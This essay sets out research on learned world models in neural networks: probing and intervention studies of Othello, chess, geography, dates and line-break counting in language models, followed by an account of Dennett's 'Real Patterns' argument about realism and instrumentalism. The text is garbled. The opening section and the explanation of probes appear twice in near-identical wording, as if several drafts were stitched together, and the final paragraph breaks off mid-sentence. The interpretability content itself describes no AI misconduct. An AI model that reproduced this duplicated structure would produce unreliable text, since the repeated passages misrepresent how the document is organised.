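# Real Patterns and Learned World Models: Realist and Instrumentalist Readings of What Neural Networks Encode

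## What a learned world model is and what has been found

A learned world model is an internal state of a neural network that maps in a simple way onto the state of whatever produced the network's input. Researchers train a network to predict the next item in a sequence and afterwards find that, without anyone designing it to, the network carries information about the world that produced the sequence, such as the contents of a game board, the latitude of a city, or the year a song came out. Computer scientists have reported such findings since the early 2020s, in networks ranging from small ones trained on a single game to commercial language models. The findings bear on an older dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether talk of representation describes something inside a system or only helps an observer predict what the system will do.

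The best-known case comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Yet a fairly simple function, applied to the numbers the network computes on its way to a prediction, recovers the contents of almost every square. The network may represent the board, or this may only be a convenient description by researchers who knew what to look for. Which reading is right depends partly on philosophy and partly on the details of the experiments, which differ a good deal in how much they establish.

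### How researchers look inside a next-item predictor

A sequence reaches the network as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or, in a game, moves. At each point the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of weights to lower the average penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, and it includes no term for whether the network represents boards, maps or calendars.

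The token passes through a stack of layers between input and output. For a given input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Every activation in the Othello network has 512 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in 512-dimensional space.

A probe is a simple function that predicts a property from activations. Suppose the property is what a certain square holds (black disc, white disc or nothing). A linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation, a list of 512 numbers, and *W* is a table of weights. Each of the three answers gets a score that is a weighted sum of those numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a step, softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That step lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions that no single weighted sum can capture. Researchers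 fit the weights on examples with known answers and test the probe on held-back examples. For a quantity such as latitude, they use linear regression and report *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. *R*² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

Because the probe is itself trained, its success may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. Researchers usually check for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random network still passes along information about its input, so the probe beats chance there too, and the relevant measure is how much better it does on the trained network. Some critics doubt that even a large difference shows whether the pattern belongs to the network or to the probe.

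A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. I will call this kind of evidence decoding. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers make an intervention. They change the activations mid-computation so that the probe's output would correspond to a different board, then check whether the network's output changes to match.

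## What a learned world model is and what has been found

A learned world model is an internal state of a neural network that maps in a simple way onto the state of whatever produced the network's input. Researchers train a network to predict the next item in a sequence, without building in any such match, and afterwards find that its internal states carry information about the world behind the sequence, such as the contents of a game board, the latitude of a city, or the year a song came out. Computer scientists have reported such findings since the early 2020s, in networks ranging from small ones trained on a single game to commercial language models. The findings bear on an older dispute in the philosophy of mind about whether talk of representation describes something inside a system or only helps an observer predict what the system will do.

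The best-known case comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. Yet a fairly simple function, applied to the numbers the network computes while making a prediction, recovers the contents of almost every square. This may mean that the network represents the board, or only that a researcher who knew what to look for finds it convenient to describe the network that way. Which reading is right depends partly on philosophy and partly on the details of the experiments, which differ a good deal in how much they establish.

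### How researchers look inside a next-item predictor

The network receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or, in a game, moves. At each point it uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. It depends only on *p*, so it doesn't directly measure whether the network represents boards, maps or calendars.

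A neural network has a stack of layers between its input and output. For each input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. In the Othello network, every activation is 512 numbers long, so one can think of it as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A probe is a simple function that predicts a property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a certain square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation and *W* is a table of weights. The score for each of the three answers is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in *x*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions that no single weighted sum can capture. Researchers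 fit the weights on examples with known answers, then test the probe on examples they held back. For a quantity such as latitude, they use linear regression and report *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. *R*² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

Since the probe is itself a trained function, it may do some of the work that its success seems to credit to the network. A common check is to fit the same kind of probe to a network of the same shape with random weights. Such a network still passes along information about its input, so the probe beats chance even there, and the quantity of interest is the gap between the untrained and the trained network. (Some critics doubt that even a wide gap settles whose pattern the probe has found.)

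Reading a property from activations in this way is called decoding. It shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, researchers carry out an intervention. They change the activations mid-computation so that the probe would report a different board, then check whether the output changes to match the new board.

Engineers sometimes reserve the phrase "world model" for a simulator that a machine runs forward to compare possible actions. This report uses the phrase in a weaker sense, which requires only a simple mapping between the machine's internal state and the state of the world outside it.

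Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents, and the content is what that state represents and can get right or wrong. In the Othello network, the candidate vehicle is a direction or region in activation space, and the candidate content is, for example, that square E6 holds a black disc. Probes and interventions locate candidate vehicles, but they are not enough on their own to determine whether an activation that fails to match the board misrepresents it or merely differs from it.

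Realism about representation is the view that representational descriptions refer to inner states that exist and have content whether or not anyone interprets them. A realist about the Othello network holds that it contained a representation of the board before anyone fitted a probe to it.

Instrumentalism is the view that such descriptions are tools for prediction and need not be literally true. An instrumentalist uses the sentence "the network represents E6 as black" as long as it helps predict the next move, without claiming anything further about what is inside the network.

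Eliminativism about a kind of state is the view that no such states exist and that a mature science will drop the words for them. An eliminativist about representation in networks would describe the weights, the activations and their correlations with the board, but would not say that the network represents the board.

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose account of "real patterns" offers a way to test these positions, placed his own view between realism and instrumentalism.

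### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A transcript lists only the squares played. A reader can tell from that list which squares are occupied, but has to replay every capture to know the colour of the disc on each one.

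Li and colleagues built on *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), in which Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess transcripts and used simple prompts to test whether the continuations fitted the board. Its evidence came from the models' outputs, and Li and colleagues wanted to look at the activations. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

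One version of the network Othello-GPT learned from championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Both had eight layers, started from random weights and used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones. The network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases after training on the synthetic games and 5.17% after training on the championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

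The network might have achieved such a score by memorizing training games. To rule that out, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million training games and left out every game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removes a quarter of all possible games. The error on sequences absent from this training set was still only 0.02%. Different sequences can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training games. But the network receives only moves as input, and it cannot have copied the continuation of a sequence missing from its training data.

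Li and colleagues then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate they found at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong in about 47% of cases, so probes recover some information about the board even from the untrained network. Training the network barely improves the accuracy of a linear probe but greatly improves that of a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's extra power cannot fully explain this improvement, because on the untrained network it does almost no better than the linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form. The encoding is imperfect. Their nonlinear probes of moderate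 size did best on squares that had held their present state for some time but not for too long, which suggests both a delay after each capture and some later loss of information.

For the interventions, Li and colleagues took a partial game with board *B* and chose an altered board *B′* that differs from it in a single square. They then moved the activation a little at a time in whatever direction made the probe's report agree better with *B′*:

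*x′* ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* measures its disagreement with *B′*, and α sets the size of the step. This is the usual procedure for training a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the activation changes. When they flipped a disc at only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original colour, because it also drew on earlier activations that still reflected the old board. So they repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

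If *N* moves are legal on the altered board, the network's *N* most probable moves should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves in the network's top *N* and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counts as two errors. In 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases with boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

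The unreachable boards matter because no training game could have contained them, so nothing the network stored about typical continuations applies to them directly. Each one still differs by only one square from a board that came up in play, so the test does not cover wholesale rearrangements. Within that range, the result rests on intervention as well as decoding, because changing what the probe reads makes the network's moves follow the new board.

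Li and colleagues also used the technique to measure how much each square matters to a predicted move. They altered the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if its predictions reflect strategy as well as legality.

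### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same synthetic-game network, with the same weights, but replaced the labels "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the current player at each step. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is therefore "yours" on the next, even though its colour hasn't changed.

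The change matters because a linear probe applies the same weights at every turn. If the network's activations have a large component along some direction whenever the disc on E6 belongs to the current player, that component indicates a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn, which it cannot do. A nonlinear probe can combine the component with information about whose turn it is, which is how the nonlinear probes in the first study found the board.

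Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on up to 3.5 million game sequences and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. At the best layer, the linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white reached 75.0%, and the nonlinear one reached 98.7%. A linear probe on a randomly initialised network reached at most 37%, but this is a weak baseline, since always answering "empty" scored higher in Li and colleagues' data. Their probabilistic baseline, which picks the most common state for each square at that stage of the game, is a fairer comparison and was right 61.8% of the time.

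Linear directions also make the intervention simpler. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" only requires adding a multiple of that square's "mine" vector to the activation at each layer, without repeatedly searching for the right edit. On 1,000 test cases with the same scoring as before, this method averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, which the first study had not tried. Moving the activation in the "empty" direction reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

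They could then follow part of the computation. A square stops being empty when a player moves there and never becomes empty again, so emptiness follows directly from the list of moves. The network computes it almost at once. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy at the start of the first layer and 98.9% after that layer's attention step, which lets a position draw information from earlier tokens. Colour takes longer, and the full probe's accuracy keeps rising until the seventh set of activations. The headline figure for "the board" therefore combines emptiness, which is nearly a copy of the input, with colour, which the network has to compute.

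Another linear direction tracks which discs the latest move has flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc made the network's moves fit a board where that disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a less clean result than the direct edits gave. Late in the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could, a first hint that the network relies partly on simpler local rules.

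Both studies examined a single small architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same two collections of games, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They define a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism" (a mapping that preserves structure). After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than the same architectures trained from scratch. Predicting two moves in a row was much harder. The models trained from scratch had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5% after the full synthetic set and 21.9% to 28.1% after the full championship set.

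Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of using probes, because they distrust what a supervised probe can pick up. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's for the same sequence of moves, and measured the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point the same way. The scores ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% when they supplied the pairs of matching activations, and from 72.6% to 97.2% when the procedure had to find the match without them. In the two best-performing models, the square closest to the predicted move in the model's internal space was a neighbour of that move on the board.

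Agreement between models is evidence that training on Othello leads different architectures to a common internal structure. It is less clear whether that structure represents the board. The models compared had each trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still made illegal moves roughly 27% to 38% of the time, so the models could hardly have shared both an accurate board and the rules for using it. Yuan and Søgaard extend the behavioural result to larger and newer models and add comparative decoding, but they ran no interventions, so the causal evidence for Othello still comes from the 2022 and 2023 experiments.

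### Chess, and a hidden variable

Nanda and colleagues' technique had worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games. This raised the possibility that a network forms a clean internal board only when trained on a huge number of random games. Adam Karvonen suspected that the human collection was too small. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), he downloaded 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the size of the Othello collection, and trained two networks on them, one with 8 layers and one with 16. The networks received the games in standard chess notation, one character at a time, so they had to learn even that "Nf3" is a move.

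Both networks learned to play chess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, a strong chess program rated roughly 1300 at that setting. In a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each of the 64 squares, with 13 possible answers (six kinds of piece in two colours, or blank). Nanda and colleagues had found that the Othello network codes discs as "mine" or "yours", so he fitted one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. On 10,000 held-out games, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller. The figures for untrained networks were 74.7% and 75.0%. This baseline looks high because a chessboard is largely blank, so the results for single kinds of piece are more informative.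 These results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real bishops, say, that a probe finds with the share of its reported bishops that are real. The score for the opponent's bishops was 0.996 in the larger trained network and 0.480 in the untrained network of the same size. The gap was much narrower for blank squares, at 0.997 against 0.818.

Karvonen intervened by finding a piece the network was about to move and subtracting the vector for that piece on that square, without changing the list of moves. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked them against a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger network and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller one.

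This test is weaker than the Othello one in one respect. A network could do well here merely by no longer moving the deleted piece, whereas the Othello score penalises a network that fails to predict newly legal moves. The edited network's errors partly make up for this weakness. Its moves were legal on the real board only 85.4% of the time, down from 99.9%, and the errors came from moving other pieces onto the deleted piece's square, as one would expect if the edit empties that square for the whole computation. As a side effect, the edit also made neighbouring pawns less distinct in the probe's reading.

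Human games also differ from random games in that the players vary in strength. The transcripts don't include the players' ratings, but an estimate of their strength would help a network predict the next move, so Karvonen looked for one. A linear probe on the larger network distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

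Karvonen also intervened on the network's representation of skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the same vector lowered it to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped more on boards that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between poor players, so the network continues it with poor moves. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

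The chess results therefore rest on both decoding and intervention, for the board and for playing strength. Unlike the board position, which follows from the moves and the rules, a player's strength can only be estimated from the moves.

Researchers have also used closed worlds other than games. Yun and colleagues, in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023), gave a network the initial layout of a simulated room, an instruction and the sequence of actions that carries it out. The actions change the layout, but the training data never included the later layouts. Probes still decoded them from the network's activations, and did so better when the training data included the language instructions.

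### Places and dates in large language models

The transcript of a board game determines the position on the board, but ordinary text may not determine where cities are, and large language models trained on it learn about cities only incidentally. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract what they called an actual map of the world from such models.

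They assembled six sets of names with known coordinates or dates: about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States, 20,000 in New York City, 37,500 historical figures with their years of death, 31,000 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,000 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They fed each name to Meta's Llama-2 models, whose weights are openly available, and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They then used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from that activation. The *R*² values on held-out names, for the smallest and the largest model, were as follows.

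| Data set | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes performed little or no better than linear ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the information is represented linearly. Probe accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompts that asked for the location made almost no difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it markedly.

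Gurnee and Tegmark ran no untrained network as a baseline, so the table lacks the comparison that anchors the game results. They did test a specific way in which a probe could manufacture a map. Suppose a model holds only a marker for each country, with nothing about where countries lie. A probe could then learn the formula

latitude ≈ Σ (average latitude of country *c*) × (1 if the place is in *c*, otherwise 0)

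and would put every city at the centre of its country. On a world map that looks impressive, but all the geometry would have come from the researcher's labels.

To separate the two cases, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one whole country left out and checked where the probes placed that country's locations. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones 0. For the 70-billion-weight model, the average error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance, when a New York borough was left out, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures when a century was left out. In the world and US data, the probes put the missing region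 on the correct side of the map but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, which the probe then translates into human coordinates. They admitted that a hierarchy of regional markers that ignores national borders would also fit the data.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from decoding, and Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model need not use a direction that a probe can read. They also ran a few small interventions on single neurons in the 7-billion-weight model whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. When they held one of these "time neurons" at a series of fixed values while the model completed prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero hurt prediction most in passages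 about climate, and seven of the ten worst-hit contexts came just before the name of a category in the Köppen climate classification. These tests link particular neurons to predictions about dates and regions. They do not edit a city's position on the decoded map and check whether the model's statements about distance or direction change with it, as a counterpart to the Othello experiment would. Gurnee and Tegmark described their maps as an ingredient of a fuller world model, and only conjectured that a causal world model lies behind them.

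Other groups have decoded geography from different models. *More than Correlation* (2023) used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of cities from two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The researchers also trained probes to minimize error measured as distance over the earth's surface, to check that the match with geography went beyond a pair of numbers.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for one direction along which the year increases steadily. A model might do better with a curve, on which one stretch separates the 1950s from the 1960s and another separates later decades. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends their approach to allow for curves, by fitting flexible functions of the date together with the linear readout that best predicts them. With about 29,500 of Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, and about 17,400 of their US places,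 the method recovered curved structures for time and space in the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. This evidence also comes from decoding, but the method assumes less about the shape of the encoding.

### Counting characters in a line of text

The most thorough recent case is about how language models predict line breaks. Much of their training text, such as old emails, scanned articles and source code, has lines of fixed width. Predicting where a line breaks requires the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in the input, where each token is just an index in a vocabulary.

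In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied the task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In one example, the implied limit is 50 characters and the last line already has 42. If the next word should be "tin", which fits, the model outputs it, but if it should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, the model outputs a line break.

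A linear probe after the first layer predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, but the model does not store the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages traced a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. The curve uses more dimensions than a single line, which would crowd neighbouring counts together, but far fewer than giving each count its own dimension. Probes fitted to identify the exact count still had a root-mean-square error of about five characters.

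They then intervened in two ways. First they set the activation to zero within the subspace that holds the curve, and compared the damage with the effect of removing a random subspace of equal size. Predictions suffered heavily only where the correct next token was a line break. In the second experiment they took the "aluminum" prompt and swapped the count. From the activation they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

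*a*(patched) = *a*(original) − μ(original count) + μ(new count)

They did this at the last two tokens and in three early layers, for a range of new counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same study traces later steps, in which the model compares the count with the line width to estimate the space left. It also reports character sequences that disrupt the count, producing a kind of optical illusion in text.

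Both decoding and intervention support the finding, in a model that was not trained for the experiment. Of the results on large language models described here, it comes closest to the standard of the Othello work. The quantity is far simpler than an Othello board, since it is a single number that the model recomputes as the line grows.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They made headway once they traced which internal features contribute to the prediction of a line break on particular prompts, and this led them to the separate counts for position and width.

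## Dennett's account of when a pattern is real

Dennett wrote about human beliefs, but his problem was much like the one neural networks raise. People predict one another's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires, and the predictions are mostly right, yet it is hard to say what in a person's head a belief is. His early work emphasized the predictive use of these ascriptions so much that many readers took him for an instrumentalist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replied with a general account of what it takes for a pattern to exist in some data, and argued that beliefs may well exist in that sense.

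### The physical, design and intentional stances

Since the 1970s Dennett had distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the system's materials and the laws of physics. They can predict, for example, that a strip of two bonded metals will bend as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what its designer or natural selection shaped it to do. If they know that the strip is part of a thermostat, they can predict that the heating will come on in a cold room without knowing anything about metals.

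Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when she moves her queen to safety because she expects her opponent to see the threat and carry it out.

Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but riskier. At 500 °C a mercury thermometer has melted and boiled, and the design stance doesn't help predict what it will do next. Dennett therefore holds that physical predictions override design predictions, which override intentional ones. But a physical prediction usually takes too much computation to be practical, and it doesn't carry over to systems built differently.

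He also held that someone confined to the physical stance would miss real structure in the world. Engel's critical essay *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995) quotes Dennett's example of Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss the structure if they don't see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. *Real Patterns* tries to justify calling this structure real.

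### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to his position for opposite reasons. The philosopher Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are useful fictions, since the earth and the moon aren't really two points pulling on each other. Fred Dretske argued that centres of gravity are real.

Dennett responded by separating two questions. The first is whether abstract objects exist at all. On that question, a centre of gravity has no stronger claim than what he calls his lost-sock centre, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points have exact definitions. The second question is which abstract objects deserve a place in science. The centre of gravity does because it helps people calculate how bodies move, whereas the lost-sock centre has no use.

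Dennett cares about the second question. He follows the philosopher Arthur Fine in setting aside ultimate metaphysics, and asks only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity.

Engel doubts that this brings Dennett much closer to realism. One can measure the usefulness of an abstract object by its success in prediction or by its fit with an independent reality. An instrumentalist would accept the first measure, so a realist needs the second, and Dennett's comparison with centres of gravity doesn't show which measure he has in mind. To answer Engel, Dennett would need a test that refers to the data as well as to the people using them.

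### The bar-code frames

Dennett's test comes from six pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars. It then changed some of the dots at random. Dennett calls the underlying pattern "bar code". The frames differ in how much noise the program added. Frame F looks like pure static, with no visible bars.

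The crudest way to send someone one of these frames is as a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. This works for any frame. If the frame has bars, the sender can instead give a rule ("ten black, ten white, repeat") and a list of exceptions. Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. So a series has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map.

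How much shorter the description gets depends on how cleverly one lists the exceptions. Dennett's own illustration gives their positions: "dots 57, 88" and so on. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions cost 90 bits, but 90 exceptions cost 900, and the advantage over the bit map has gone. A better method is to mark every dot "right" or "wrong" and compress the string of marks. If a share *q* of the dots is wrong, the best code needs on average

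*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits per dot. This quantity is the binary entropy. It is near 0 when exceptions are rare, because the marks are then almost all alike, and it reaches 1 when half the dots are wrong. For a whole frame the exceptions cost about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits. University notes on the reprint of the paper in an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys give the noise ratios, from which the costs follow.

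| Frame | Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left to pay for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The last column matters because stating the rule also takes bits. If that takes 50 bits, bar code is a real pattern in every frame except F, and it would stop being one at a noise level of about 36%. That limit depends on the amount of data. At 45% noise, the rule saves only 6.5 bits on 900 dots, fewer than the 50 needed to state it, but about 650 bits on 90,000 dots.

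Ordinary image files behave similarly. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, quoted on the website Geometry Matters, compressed six 65-kilobyte images, each noisier than the last. The compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

Dennett requires a system of description to be general. Otherwise, sender and receiver could defeat the test by agreeing to call the frames A to F, and the message "F" would then transmit a frame of static in a few bits. Naming every possible frame of 900 dots takes names up to 900 bits long, so the saving disappears.

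Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". So a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If someone rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, it would look random to almost everyone, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The same pattern would still be in the data. Whether people notice a pattern also depends on their skill. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares.

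Frame F is a good example of a hidden pattern, though the pattern is not bar code. Its noise came from a computer's random-number generator, and Dennett points out in a footnote that such generators are short programs whose output anyone with a copy could reproduce exactly. With enough dots, the generator would give a much shorter description than the bit map. The frame therefore has a pattern by Dennett's definition, even though people can't see one in it.

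Often the receiver doesn't need an exact copy. Dennett notes that one may care only that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, not which dots are wrong, in which case A and C count as the same pattern. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book of his, observes that compression works quite differently when the copy can be inexact. One can produce another series of coin tosses with the same statistics as the first just by tossing a coin, so randomness has a very short description. Bits saved over the bit map measure pattern only if the goal is to recover the particular data.

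### Jones and Brown

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the plain bar code pattern and expects to lose about a third of the time, as he would with frame E. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's rule is far more complicated, but he loses only about 5% of his bets.

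Brown tells Jones that his own pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that if his pattern were an illusion, he would be broke. At even odds, Jones makes about 34 cents on the dollar against Brown's 90, so he comes out ahead if his simpler rule lets him place three times as many bets in an afternoon. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. He later put the test in the same terms, asking of a pattern, "can you make money betting on it?" (quoted in Boda, 2022, *Sociophysics*).

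Over 900 dots, Jones needs about 823 bits to encode the exceptions to his pattern and Brown needs about 258, so Brown has the shorter full description unless his rule takes some 565 bits more than Jones's. Dennett doesn't choose between the patterns by length alone, because the better one to use also depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much time there is to calculate. Many such choices are the result of evolution. An insect-eating bird has to track insects one at a time, while an anteater, in an example Dennett takes from William Wimsatt, averages over the area where the ants are. Engineers also make such choices when they use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate.

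Whether a description is more compact than the bit map is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the observer's interests. Observers do have a practical choice among the descriptions that pass this test, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which one is correct. He extends the point from dots to people. Two interpretations of a woman he calls Ella might both predict her behavior well over the years and still disagree about something as grave as suicide.

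### A chess computer in the Game of Life

The dot frames don't do anything, unlike people, so Dennett turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as an intermediate case. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

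This one rule is the whole physics of the Life world. Anyone who knows the state of the grid can use the rule to work out every later state without error, so there is no noise from the physical stance.

Anyone watching the grid, though, soon starts talking about larger things. A row of three cells turns into a column and back again, repeating forever. A group of five cells called a glider changes shape and returns to its original form four ticks later, one cell further along a diagonal. Another group, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. One can predict where a glider will be without checking the individual cells, provided that nothing gets in its way. Since the cells themselves never move, Dennett asks whether gliders really do, or whether there are only patterns of cells switching on and off. If the latter, he asks whether one should at least call the moving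 patterns real. Descriptions at this level are short but a little risky, since stray debris can break a glider.

Players of the game have shown that gliders and eaters could serve as the parts of a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation. William Poundstone estimated in a book on the game that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, a screen showing the pattern would be three kilometres across, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow to anyone far enough away to see all of it.

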